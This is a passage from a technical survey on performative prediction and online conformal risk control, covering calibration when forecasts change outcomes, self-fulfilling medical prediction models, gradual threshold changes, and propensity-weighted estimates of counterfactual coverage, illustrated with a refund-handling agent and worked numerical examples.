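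The theorems use a stronger form of calibration. Let $x$ be the facts of a case, $p$ the forecast and $y$ the outcome. A test $c(x,p)$ gives each combination of case and forecast a weight between −1 and 1. One test might give a weight of 1 to first-time customers and 0 to everyone else. A forecaster is performatively multicalibrated to within $\xi$ if every test in a chosen collection satisfies

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x,p)(y-p)]\,\big|\le \xi,$$

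where the outcomes are those that follow from the forecasts. If the only test gives every case a weight of 1, the forecasts need only be right on average.

Perdomo starts with an online algorithm that has a sequence-wise guarantee. For every test and every sequence of $T$ cases and outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses after seeing the forecasts,

$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)\Big|\le B(T),$$

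where $B(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. The algorithm runs for $n$ rounds in the world that reacts to it, and someone saves the forecasting rule it uses in each round. The final forecaster picks one of the saved rules at random for each new case. With $N$ tests, its calibration error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{B(n)}{n}+4\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The proof has three steps:

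1. The online guarantee holds for every sequence, including one in which outcomes react to the forecasts. The average weighted error during the run is therefore at most $B(n)/n$.
2. The error in each round differs from its expected value only by chance. These differences mostly cancel out over many rounds, and the square-root term allows for what remains.
3. Because the final forecaster picks a saved rule at random, its expected error is the average of the expected errors in the $n$ rounds.

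The last step works only if people respond to a given forecast in the same way throughout. If customers gradually learn to exploit the forecasts, the guarantee for the original run still holds, but the guarantee for the final forecaster may not.

Earlier work on stable models usually assumed that a small change in the forecast has a small effect on the outcome. This assumption fails if a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, because a small change in the forecast can then determine whether a student gets help. Perdomo's theorem allows such jumps.

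The K29 algorithm, which Vovk and others published in 2005, has a suitable guarantee. It adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases with similar forecasts. It looks for a forecast at which this sum is zero, so that the next error can't add to an existing bias. If there is none, it forecasts 0 or 1. For $N$ tests that change continuously with the forecast, $B(T)=\sqrt{NT}$. With ten tests and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the final forecaster's error is 0.124 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million.

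The second theorem shows that these forecasters are stable. Suppose that outcomes are either 0 or 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(p-y)^2$, and the tests include $p-\tfrac12$ and, for each rival forecaster $h$, $h(x)-\tfrac12$. If a forecaster is calibrated to within $\xi$ on these tests, no rival can beat it by more than $2\xi$ on the data it produces. The argument is as follows:

1. Replace the real outcomes with simulated ones, drawn so that each event happens with exactly the forecast probability. Calibration ensures that this changes the expected loss of the forecaster, and of each rival, by at most $\xi$.
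2. No rival can do better on the simulated outcomes, because the forecasts are the true probabilities there.
3. On the real outcomes, a rival's advantage is therefore at most $\xi+\xi=2\xi$.

The third result shows how little this can mean. Perdomo describes an event whose probability depends only on the forecast:

$$g(p)=\begin{cases}p+0.01 & \text{if } p\le 0.5,\\ p-0.01 & \text{if } p>0.5.\end{cases}$$

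No single forecast comes true, since the event is always slightly more or less likely than forecast. But a forecaster can choose at random between 1/2 and $1/2+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is tiny. The first forecast is 0.01 too low and the second 0.01 too high, so the calibration error on any test $c$ is

$$\frac{0.01}{2}\,\big|\,c(1/2)-c(1/2+\alpha)\,\big|.$$

For any test that changes continuously with the forecast, this goes to zero as $\alpha$ does. The forecaster can therefore come arbitrarily close to passing each of these tests.

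The calibrated forecaster's squared error is about 0.25, because its forecasts are always close to 1/2 and the outcome is 0 or 1. A constant forecast of 0 would make the probability of the event 0.01, and the squared error would then be only 0.01. Perdomo describes the calibrated forecaster's risk as the maximum, but constant forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 are worse by 0.0001.

So a guarantee can hold however outcomes respond to forecasts and still allow a forecaster that is 25 times less accurate than necessary. Finding the better forecast requires knowing how outcomes would respond to forecasts that the current system doesn't make. Perdomo notes that earlier work with M. P. Kim does this by learning a model of the response. This leads to optimal forecasters when there are finitely many possible decisions.

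Data from people who have already seen the forecasts may also be a poor guide to everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study an app whose existing and potential users both react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users respond by doing what the app predicts, while the wider population does the opposite. They also find a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

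An optimal forecaster may not benefit anyone, because accuracy doesn't measure whether outcomes are good or bad. In Perdomo's example, the event happens 99% of the time after a forecast of 1 and 1% of the time after a forecast of 0, so both forecasts have the same error. If the event is a late refund, customers will strongly prefer the forecast of 0. A company that cares about the outcome has to include it in the loss.

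### Medical predictions that come true by causing harm

In medicine, a harmful decision can even make predictions look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical center decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has withdrawn treatment from the patients it would have helped.

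The following invented figures show the effect. Half of the patients have each kind of tumor.

| Tumor | Six-month survival when everyone has radiotherapy | Six-month survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 40% |

Researchers often judge such models by discrimination, or how well they separate patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which in this example is the chance that the model gives a higher prediction to a random survivor than to a random patient who died, counting ties as half. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the new policy widens the gap between the two groups. Anyone who judged the model by its AUC would conclude that the deployment had gone well.

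Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens under some simplifying assumptions. There is one binary treatment, one binary outcome and one binary feature. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

Under these assumptions, the AUC stays the same or rises if, in both groups, the predicted outcome is never certain or impossible and the treatment never makes it less likely. Deployment harms a group if it takes away a treatment that helps the group or introduces one that hurts it. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so a successful validation study doesn't show that the new policy will help patients.

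A change in the AUC can reveal whether deployment was harmful, but its meaning depends on the outcome and the earlier policy:

| Predicted outcome | Policy before deployment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good, such as survival | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
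| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. Treatment and survival don't change for the patients with the better prognosis, so the AUC can rise only if the other patients do worse.

This table can compare the new policy with the old one because it uses data from both, on the assumption that nothing else changed. If a better drug arrived in the same month as the model, the comparison could be wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table to look for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper evaluation. For new models, they prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

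To test whether the problem needs extreme conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the AUC before and after deployment in more than 4,600 settings, using values listed in their 2023 preprint. The treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 0.4 and 2.5, and its effect could differ between the groups. The results in every setting agreed with the table. Some harmful deployments had a higher AUC even when the treatment was beneficial on average and had a similar effect in both groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Moderate treatment effects are therefore enough to cause the problem, but these calculations don't measure how common it is in hospitals.

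The situation in the last row of the table can also lead to the opposite mistake, rejecting a good model. Suppose a model correctly identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors then give them a drug that prevents most of the attacks. The model's predictions now look too high, and the hospital might abandon a model that saves lives. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a published model based on health records. The model's measured accuracy fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model had not changed.

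Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many bad outcomes the model's alerts prevented. Suppose a model raises alerts for 200 of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would have a heart attack without treatment. Treatment prevents 60 of these attacks, so only 40 of the 200 alerts, or 20%, appear correct. Adding back the 60 prevented attacks gives the true figure of 50%. The method has to estimate the 60 from the treatment's effect, which requires data on everything that influences both who receives treatment and who has a heart attack. As they acknowledge, nobody can test whether the data include all of this.

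### Calibrated before and after deployment

Discrimination can improve when patients do worse, so one might check calibration instead. In the radiotherapy example, this check would reveal a problem, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive for six months, but only 20% do under the new policy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that passes this check is useless for choosing treatments. Let $\mu_0(x)$ be the probability of the outcome in group $x$ before deployment and $\mu_1(x)$ the probability afterwards. Let $\pi_0(x)$ and $\pi_1(x)$ be 1 if doctors treated the group before and after, and 0 if they didn't. Then

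$$\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)=\big(\pi_1(x)-\pi_0(x)\big)\times\big(\text{effect of the treatment in group }x\big).$$

A model that is calibrated before and after deployment predicts both $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu_1(x)$ correctly, so the two must be equal. Either the group's treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect on the group, so deploying the model made no difference to anyone's outcome.

A model that changes outcomes must therefore lose its calibration, whether the change is good or bad. The usual response is to retrain it. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model predicts survival of 60% and 20%. Because the center keeps treating only the patients with slow-growing tumors, the model is now calibrated and stable. Its AUC is still 0.71, but patients with fast-growing tumors still go without a treatment that would help them. The model's average squared error is 0.20, compared with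 0.24 for calibrated predictions when everyone had radiotherapy. The harmful policy is an improvement by that measure because withholding the treatment makes deaths easier to predict.

The harm can also last after medicine improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a hospital that uses a model to decide who may receive a form of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital denies it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, such as people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without it, their survival may get worse. If the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

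### Changing the threshold in small steps

A company can limit the danger by moving gradually away from a known safe setting and allowing for how people might react to each step. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a method with a guarantee. This report keeps its convention that a larger λ means bolder decisions, which is the reverse of the paper's.

The method starts at a setting with no loss at all, such as sending every credit application to a human reviewer. In each round, it does the following:

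1. It collects $n$ cases under the current setting, $\lambda_t$.
2. For each bolder setting $\lambda'$, it calculates the average loss that $\lambda'$ would have had on those cases, $\hat R(\lambda_t,\lambda')$.
3. It adds a margin $m$ for sampling error and a margin $\tau(\lambda'-\lambda_t)$ for people's response to the change.
4. It adopts the boldest setting for which the total is no more than the tolerance:

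$$\hat R(\lambda_t,\lambda')+m+\tau(\lambda'-\lambda_t)\le\varepsilon.$$

The method stops when the next step would be smaller than a minimum size.

The response margin protects against performative effects. In the refund example, λ = 0.10 has an average loss of 0.038 on requests collected at λ = 0.04. A company with a tolerance of 0.05 might therefore switch directly to λ = 0.10, where the performative risk is 0.084. With $\tau=0.8$, the response margin is 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048. Adding this to the average loss gives a total of at least 0.086, which is above the tolerance, so the method would not make this switch.

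The guarantee depends on a limit to how strongly people respond. Li and colleagues assume that changing λ by some amount changes the distribution of losses by at most γ times that amount, and that τ is at least γ. They measure the change with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the losses have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must also rise continuously as decisions become bolder. If all this holds, then

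$$\text{PR}(\lambda')\;\le\; R(\lambda_t,\lambda')+\gamma(\lambda'-\lambda_t)\;\le\;\varepsilon-(\tau-\gamma)(\lambda'-\lambda_t)\;\le\;\varepsilon,$$

where $R(\lambda_t,\lambda')$ is the expected value of $\hat R(\lambda_t,\lambda')$. The middle step can fail because of an unlucky sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability $1-\delta$. It covers every setting used along the way. If the method makes any progress, the theorem also ensures that the final setting is not much more cautious than necessary.

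Li and colleagues acknowledge that γ is usually unknown and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the application. That may be reasonable when many people each respond a little. The range is much harder to estimate when a gang stays away until λ reaches 0.07 and then sends thousands of forged claims. A tiny change in λ can then change the losses a great deal, so no moderate value of γ would be large enough. The refund shop also has no setting without losses, since its staff make mistakes too.

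### The credit experiment

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of about 150,000 borrowers, of whom about 10,000 had a serious delinquency, such as falling far behind on payments. A model estimated each applicant's risk. The system automatically approved applicants with low estimates and sent the others to a human reviewer. The loss was 1 if the system automatically approved someone who later had a serious delinquency, and 0 otherwise.

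The applicants' response was simulated. Anyone who could qualify for automatic approval by lowering their estimated risk by 0.3 did so, without becoming any more likely to repay. The tolerance was an average loss of 0.3, which would be very high for a real lender but made sense here because about 43% of people in the selected sample had a delinquency.

With 2,000 applicants per round and $\delta=0.1$, the theorem requires the final risk to be between 0.218 and 0.3 in at least 90% of runs. The calculated upper limit on γ was 1.38. Each value of τ was tested on 1,000 different splits of the data. Almost every run ended within the required range with τ = 2, which satisfies the assumption, and with τ = 1. The failure rate passed 10% only somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, so the calculated limit on γ was cautious for this simulation. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more rounds.

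A second experiment assigned a random cost to each delinquency and limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, with a target of 0.25. It used 10,000 applicants per round because only 6.4% of people in this sample had a delinquency. Every run ended within the intended range.

These results confirm that the method can control risk when the response is as mild as the theorem assumes. The experiment doesn't test whether real applicants respond that mildly, since the researchers chose the response themselves.

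### A limit on risk without a comparison

*Performative Risk Control* gives a guarantee on the performative risk of each threshold the lender deploys. Unlike the realized bound for the refund controller, this guarantee covers a new threshold before anyone has used it. To do this, it assumes a limit on how much people respond, an assumption the realized bound doesn't need.

Li and colleagues don't compare the threshold's risk with that of other models. A final risk of 0.28 would satisfy a tolerance of 0.3 even if a different scoring model, or loan officers working alone, would have had a risk of 0.1.

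Their assumption could support a comparison between nearby thresholds. Suppose the current threshold has an average loss of 0.10, and a slightly more cautious one would have lost 0.07 on the same applicants. If the response to the change can add at most 0.02 to that loss, then, ignoring sampling error, the more cautious threshold is safer because its risk would be at most 0.09. But this reasoning doesn't extend to a different scoring model or to loan officers, because γ only limits the response to changes in λ.

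The method also requires the losses that less cautious thresholds would have caused on the current applicants. These can be calculated in the experiment because the dataset records whether each person had a delinquency. But a lender that rejects someone after a review never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

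## Estimating the losses of actions that were not taken

A lender can learn about the applicants it would normally reject by approving some of them at random. If it records how likely each approval was, it can estimate what it would have lost by approving everyone. A shop that handles refunds can use the same method to estimate one-step counterfactuals, which are the losses that different actions would have caused with the earlier history unchanged.

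### Dividing by the propensity

The propensity of action $b$ at step $t$, written $p_t(b)$, is the probability with which the system chose that action. Let $I_t(b)$ be 1 if the system took $b$ and 0 if it took another action. The shop can estimate the loss of $b$ at every step with

$$\hat\ell_t(b)=\frac{I_t(b)}{p_t(b)}\,\ell_t(a_{1:t-1},b).$$

If the system took $b$, the loss in this formula is the realized loss. If it took another action, the estimate is zero, so the shop can compute the estimate using only losses it has observed.

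The estimate for a single step is crude. At a propensity of 0.1, a mistake counts as ten mistakes one time in ten and as none the other nine times. On average that is one mistake, and the same is true for any propensity above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\ell_t(b)\big]=p_t(b)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(a_{1:t-1},b)}{p_t(b)}+\big(1-p_t(b)\big)\cdot 0=\ell_t(a_{1:t-1},b).$$

Over many steps the errors mostly cancel, so the average of the estimates comes close to the one-step average for a policy that always takes $b$. To assess a policy that varies its actions, the shop uses the action that policy would have picked at each step. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the idea in 1952 for surveys that are more likely to include some people than others.

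The calculation needs two conditions. The first, positivity, requires the propensity of every action of interest to stay above some fixed minimum, $p_{\min}$. The refund controller violates it because λ alone determines who handles each request, so every propensity is 0 or 1. The second, no unmeasured confounding, requires the choice of action to be unrelated to the losses the actions would cause, given the information on record. This holds if a computer picks the action with a random number and nobody overrides it.

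### Easy and hard requests

Suppose that the shop predicts, for each request, a range for what the case will cost if the agent settles it. Call this action B. A miss occurs when the cost falls outside the range. The shop receives 5,000 easy requests and 5,000 hard ones, and its system takes action B with probability 0.9 on easy requests and 0.1 on hard ones. The range misses 2% of the time on easy requests and 40% of the time on hard ones. If chance produces exactly the expected numbers, the record looks like this:

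| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Times the system took B | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Recorded misses | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| Recorded misses divided by the propensity | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| Misses if the system had always taken B | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |

The recorded miss rate for B is 290/5,000 = 5.8%, but nine tenths of those requests were easy. Over all 10,000 requests, B would have missed 21% of the time. Dividing each recorded miss by its propensity recovers the 21%, because each hard request that the agent settled then counts as ten.

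The weighted estimate from a real run would typically differ from 21% by about 1.3 percentage points, assuming the 2,100 requests that B would miss are fixed and only the choice of action is random. If the system had taken B on only 1% of hard requests, the typical error would be 4.4 points, because the estimate would depend on about 20 misses, each counted a hundred times.

Weighting can't correct for influences that weren't recorded. Suppose a supervisor reads the agent's hard cases, notices half of the ones that would lead to a miss, and takes those over without logging the change. The record then contains 100 hard misses instead of 200. The weighted estimate falls to (100 + 1,000)/10,000 = 11%, and the error can't be detected from the data.

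### Three kinds of coverage

Qiao and colleagues build an online method on this weighting. In their setting, the system announces a range $C_t(b)$ for every action at each step, picks one action at random with known probabilities, and sees only that action's outcome. Write $Y_t(b)$ for the outcome that action $b$ would have. They distinguish three shares of outcomes that fall inside their ranges:

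- Marginal coverage counts the actions taken over the whole run: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\{Y_t(a_t)\in C_t(a_t)\}$.
- Action-conditional coverage counts only the $N(b)$ steps at which the system took $b$: $\frac{1}{N(b)}\sum_{t:\,a_t=b}\mathbf{1}\{Y_t(b)\in C_t(b)\}$.
- Counterfactual coverage counts every step, whichever action the system took: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\{Y_t(b)\in C_t(b)\}$.

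In the example, B's action-conditional coverage is 94.2% and its counterfactual coverage is 79%. B's ranges are therefore much too narrow for a target of 90%, but a manager with that target would conclude from the record that they are wider than necessary.

In their first theorem, Qiao and colleagues show that the marginal coverage of the standard method, adaptive conformal inference, approaches its target on every sequence, no matter how the system picks its actions. With a 10% target for misses, a starting index of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, marginal coverage over 20,000 steps is within 0.009 of its target. The proof adds up the updates, as in the proof for the refund controller.

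The second theorem shows that counterfactual coverage can stay wrong however long the run is. The proof uses two kinds of request and two actions. All outcomes have the same average, but which action has steadier outcomes depends on the kind of request. The system takes the steadier action with probability 3/4. Each action is the steadier one for half of all requests, but steady outcomes make up three quarters of its record. A range set to contain 90% of the recorded outcomes therefore converges to a width that is too narrow for the requests as a whole. If the unsteady outcomes vary twice as much as the steady ones, the range would contain only about 84% of all outcomes.

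In general, the theorem gives a world in which the expected gap between counterfactual coverage and its target is at least

$$c\,\rho-L\,\varepsilon_T.$$

Here $\rho$ measures how much the choice of action changes the distribution of outcomes, $\varepsilon_T$ measures how far the method is from the target on each action's recorded outcomes, and $c$ and $L$ are positive constants. The gap is therefore more certain when the method fits the recorded outcomes better.

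The theorem applies only to methods that fit each action's range to that action's own record. A better prediction model can remove the problem. If the shop knows how much outcomes vary for each kind of request, it can scale the ranges to match, so it no longer matters which requests each action received. In a simulation by Qiao and colleagues, scaling by the true variation cut the standard method's gap from 0.283 to 0.007, while scaling by a rough running estimate cut it only to 0.116.

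### The weighted update

To correct the gap, the new method keeps a separate control variable $\lambda_t(b)$ for each action, where a larger value means a narrower range. Let $m_t(b)$ be 1 if the outcome of $b$ falls outside its range and 0 otherwise. The update is the one the refund controller uses, except that an estimated miss replaces the realized loss:

$$\lambda_{t+1}(b)=\lambda_t(b)+\eta\,\big(\varepsilon-Z_t(b)\big),\qquad Z_t(b)=\frac{I_t(b)}{p_t(b)}\,m_t(b).$$

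With ε = 0.1 and a propensity of 0.05, a recorded miss lowers $\lambda_t(b)$ by 19.9η. Every other step raises it by 0.1η, including those when the system takes a different action.

Adding up the updates again gives an exact identity, this time for the average of the estimates $Z_t(b)$. These differ from the true misses by chance, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of on every run. The only randomness it needs is in the system's own choices, so the outcomes can follow any pattern. They can even depend on everything the system did before, as long as they don't depend on the current random draw.

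With $K$ actions and a suitable step size, Qiao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the counterfactual coverage of every action is within a constant multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{T\,p_{\min}}}+\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{T\,p_{\min}}$$

of its target. The product $T\,p_{\min}$ is the number of times the system would take an action that always had the minimum propensity. For 20,000 steps and a minimum of 0.025 it is 500, and the error behaves like sampling error in a survey of 500 people. Halving it takes four times as many steps or four times the minimum propensity. The realized bound shrinks much faster, in proportion to $1/T$.

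Qiao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case with at least four actions, no method can improve on this slow rate by more than a constant factor unless it often gives ranges that are too wide or too narrow to be useful.

### Doubly robust correction

Plain weighting needs the true propensities. A doubly robust estimate adds a model $\hat\mu_t(b)$ that predicts the probability of a miss from the facts of the case. It uses the recorded outcomes only to correct the model's errors:

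$$Z^{\text{DR}}_t(b)=\hat\mu_t(b)+\frac{I_t(b)}{\hat p_t(b)}\big(m_t(b)-\hat\mu_t(b)\big),$$

where $\hat p_t(b)$ is the propensity the shop believes it used. If $\mu_t(b)$ is the true probability of a miss, the average error of this estimate is

$$\frac{\big(\hat\mu_t(b)-\mu_t(b)\big)\big(\hat p_t(b)-p_t(b)\big)}{\hat p_t(b)}.$$

The two errors are multiplied together, so the estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. The table shows this for the easy and hard requests, where the true answer is 21%. The wrong propensities are 0.5 for every request, and the wrong model predicts misses on 5% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones.

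| Estimate of B's miss rate | Correct propensities | Wrong propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 21% | 5.8% |
| Doubly robust, correct model | 21% | 21% |
| Doubly robust, wrong model | 21% | 15.8% |

A good model also reduces the noise. With the correct model and propensities, the typical error of the estimate falls from 1.3 to 1.0 percentage points.

*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) had already proved a similar property for ranges fitted once to a stored dataset. These ranges have approximately the right coverage if the researcher accurately estimates either the propensities or the spread of outcomes. Qiao and colleagues extend the idea to a system that keeps updating while its own choices determine the data.

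### What the experiments found

Most of the simulations by Qiao and colleagues ran for 20,000 steps with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives the counterfactual gap, which is the largest difference between any action's counterfactual coverage and the target.

| Test | Standard method | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions with different average outcomes | 0.252 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
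| Two actions with different variation | 0.230 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 20 actions | 0.418 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Two actions, wrong propensities | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.030 |
| Open Bandit, women's items | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Open Bandit, men's items | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Stock trading | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

In the simulated tasks with correct propensities, weighting removes most of the gap. In a further test with five actions, the standard method's marginal coverage, which is measured on recorded outcomes, was exactly on target at 0.900, but its counterfactual gap was 0.233. The weighted method had a gap of 0.025 and a marginal coverage of 0.969. Even a method given every action's outcome had a marginal coverage of 0.973. The system mostly took each action on requests where its outcomes were easy to predict, so ranges wide enough for all requests were wider than necessary for the requests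 where the action was taken. In this situation, a company that uses one width per action can't exactly meet both the marginal and the counterfactual targets.

In the same test, rarely taking an action did not by itself cause a large gap. The system took two of the actions only 5% of the time each, but chose them without regard to the request, and their gaps under the standard method were below 0.01. The action it took half of the time had a gap of 0.186, because the system chose it mainly for requests it suited.

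In the last three rows, the differences are too small to show an advantage for weighting. Selection apparently had little effect on coverage in these tasks, in which case weighting can add noise without removing much bias. The Open Bandit data come from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, but the experiment generated its outcomes from estimated click rates, because real data don't contain outcomes for items a visitor wasn't shown. The stock test covered four companies over 2,500 trading days.

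Plain weighting fails badly when the recorded propensities are wrong. Replacing the true propensities with equal ones for every action made its gap in the two-action test as large as the standard method's. In a separate test on the men's items, the same mistake raised its gap from 0.027 to 0.228, far worse than not weighting at all. The doubly robust method's gap rose only from 0.026 to 0.037 in that test. But its gap was 0.306 in a simulation with ten kinds of request, where the propensities were wrong and the model ignored the kind of request.

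A simpler weighted method did about as well as the new ones. It sets each action's range from that action's last 500 recorded errors, weighted by propensity. Its gap in the five-action test was 0.016. When feedback arrived 1,000 steps late, its gap was 0.038, compared with 0.137 for the doubly robust method. The propensities therefore seem to matter more than the choice of update rule.

### Methods that see only the chosen action

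Several other online methods work with feedback on the chosen action alone, but most of them bound realized losses.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes the system closest to the refund agent. A language model answers a question if its confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. A user then marks the answer right or wrong. The method limits the share of wrong answers among those given, even if the user picks questions in response to the system's earlier behavior. For the shop, this would limit the agent's own error rate, which the realized bound doesn't do.

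The method picks a threshold at random for each question and uses a form of propensity weighting to compare thresholds. When the model answers, the result reveals the loss of every threshold that would have let it answer, since all of them lead to the same reply. When the model abstains, nobody learns whether its answer would have been right. The guarantee is fairly loose on runs of moderate length. With 30,000 questions and 1,000 possible thresholds, it allows the error rate to exceed its target by up to 7.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, even if the model answers every question. In a simulated conversation with a target of 10%, Lee and colleagues measured an error rate of about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% for a model that always answered.

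*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) also considers the cost of the chosen action. In one example, a ride-sharing company decides how many drivers to notify about a request. It sees whether one of them took the ride, but not which other drivers would have accepted. The method keeps the success rate, a realized quantity, near its target on every sequence of requests. It also brings the cost close to that of the best policy that meets the target, but this comparison involves policies the company didn't use, and the guarantee holds only if the requests are independent draws from one distribution.

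In other settings, the system learns the right answer only if that answer was among those it offered. A person searching for a document can point it out if it appears in the results, but otherwise can only report that it is missing. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) explains that a method that ignores the failed searches will overestimate its accuracy, then show fewer results and fail more often. The paper's own method starts by showing everything and only narrows the results, with a margin for sampling error. It assumes independent draws from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops that assumption, but bounds only the miss rate of the results the system actually shows.

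Weighting can also compensate for realized losses that nobody observed. The refund controller has so far relied on audits that catch every mistake immediately. If the shop instead audits each request with probability 0.1, it can multiply the step size by ten whenever it does an audit. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of update for a robot whose human teacher corrects it only some of the time. With this update, the shop would need a step size smaller than its current 0.05, because otherwise one discovered mistake would lower λ by 0.475, enough to make an agent that started at λ = 0.3 hand over every request.

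Audits can also take time, and the shop may be able to keep only a few cases open at once. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, choose at random which cases to follow and weight the results. Their bound holds for any data and covers all cases, including those whose loss nobody ever sees, but it limits the expected loss over the method's random choices, not the loss on each run. If audits take at most $d$ steps and the shop can follow $k$ cases at a time, the difference from the target shrinks like $(d/T)^{k/(k+1)}$, compared with $d/T$ if it can follow every case. With $d=100$ and $T=10{,}000$, these rates are 0.1 for one case, 0.025 for four and 0.01 with no limit, ignoring constants. These estimates are still about the policy in use, since they fill in the outcomes of actions the shop took but didn't check.

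### The price of exploration

To estimate what other actions would have done, a system has to take them sometimes, including when it expects them to be worse. Qiao and colleagues measured this cost in a simulation with ten actions:

| Minimum propensity | Counterfactual gap (doubly robust) | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.226 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.199 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.910 |

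The excess loss is relative to taking the best action for each request. Some trade-off of this kind is provably unavoidable. For methods that mostly avoid useless ranges, the counterfactual gap multiplied by the total excess loss can't fall below a fixed constant in the worst case, so halving the gap doubles the lower bound on the total excess loss.

Suppose λ is 0.04 and the refund shop sends each request to the other party with probability 0.05. With the figures from the original run, this adds about 13 mistakes to the expected 420. Nearly all of them come from the roughly 100 requests that the agent rates as risky but now has to settle.

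The shop also wouldn't learn much. It wants to know whether the agent would make fewer mistakes than people on the 2,000 borderline requests, where the true figures are 100 for the agent and 140 for people. With 5% of these requests going to the agent, the estimated difference would typically be off by about 45 mistakes, and the comparison would favor people in nearly one run out of five. It would be better to assign each borderline request by coin toss and not randomize the rest. The typical error would then be 15 to 21 mistakes, and the exploration would prevent about 20 mistakes because the agent is better at these requests. The shop couldn't know that in advance, but it could expect few extra mistakes from randomizing requests that the agent and people handle about equally well.

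This reasoning fails when a single action can do lasting damage. In the earlier example, settling one request exposes a flaw that costs the shop 5% of every later claim. An agent that settles each request with a probability of at least 0.05 has at least a 99.4% chance of exposing the flaw within the first 100 requests. Similarly, a hospital can't randomly withhold a treatment it knows to be life-saving. In such cases the operator has to give up positivity for the dangerous actions, so weighting can't estimate their losses.

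Exploration can also conflict with the realized bound. The eventually safe premise relies on people handling every request when λ is low. If the agent kept receiving 5% of requests at random, it could make several mistakes within 50 requests and violate the premise. The shop can preserve the bound by suspending exploration whenever λ is at or below $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$. But λ gets that low only after a run of mistakes, so the shop would have no data on how the agent handles requests in the worst periods.

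### Single steps on the recorded history

Qiao and colleagues state that their method identifies outcomes one step at a time, given the history that occurred, but not the outcomes of other sequences of actions. The propensities correct for how the system assigned the requests it received, but not for how its earlier decisions affected which requests arrived.

The shop could estimate the one-step average for λ = 0.10 by tossing a coin for the borderline requests, but it could not estimate the higher loss that λ = 0.10 would lead to once customers responded with doctored claims. Some customers might also react to the coin tosses, though probably less than to an agent that settled every borderline request.

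In the fraud world, random trials of the old program might reveal even less. If the shop used that program for one request in twenty, a forged claim would usually go to the agent, which checks order numbers, so the gang might still stay away. The shop would then have no data on the forged claims it would receive if the program handled every request.

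## Bounding the risk of a policy before it is used

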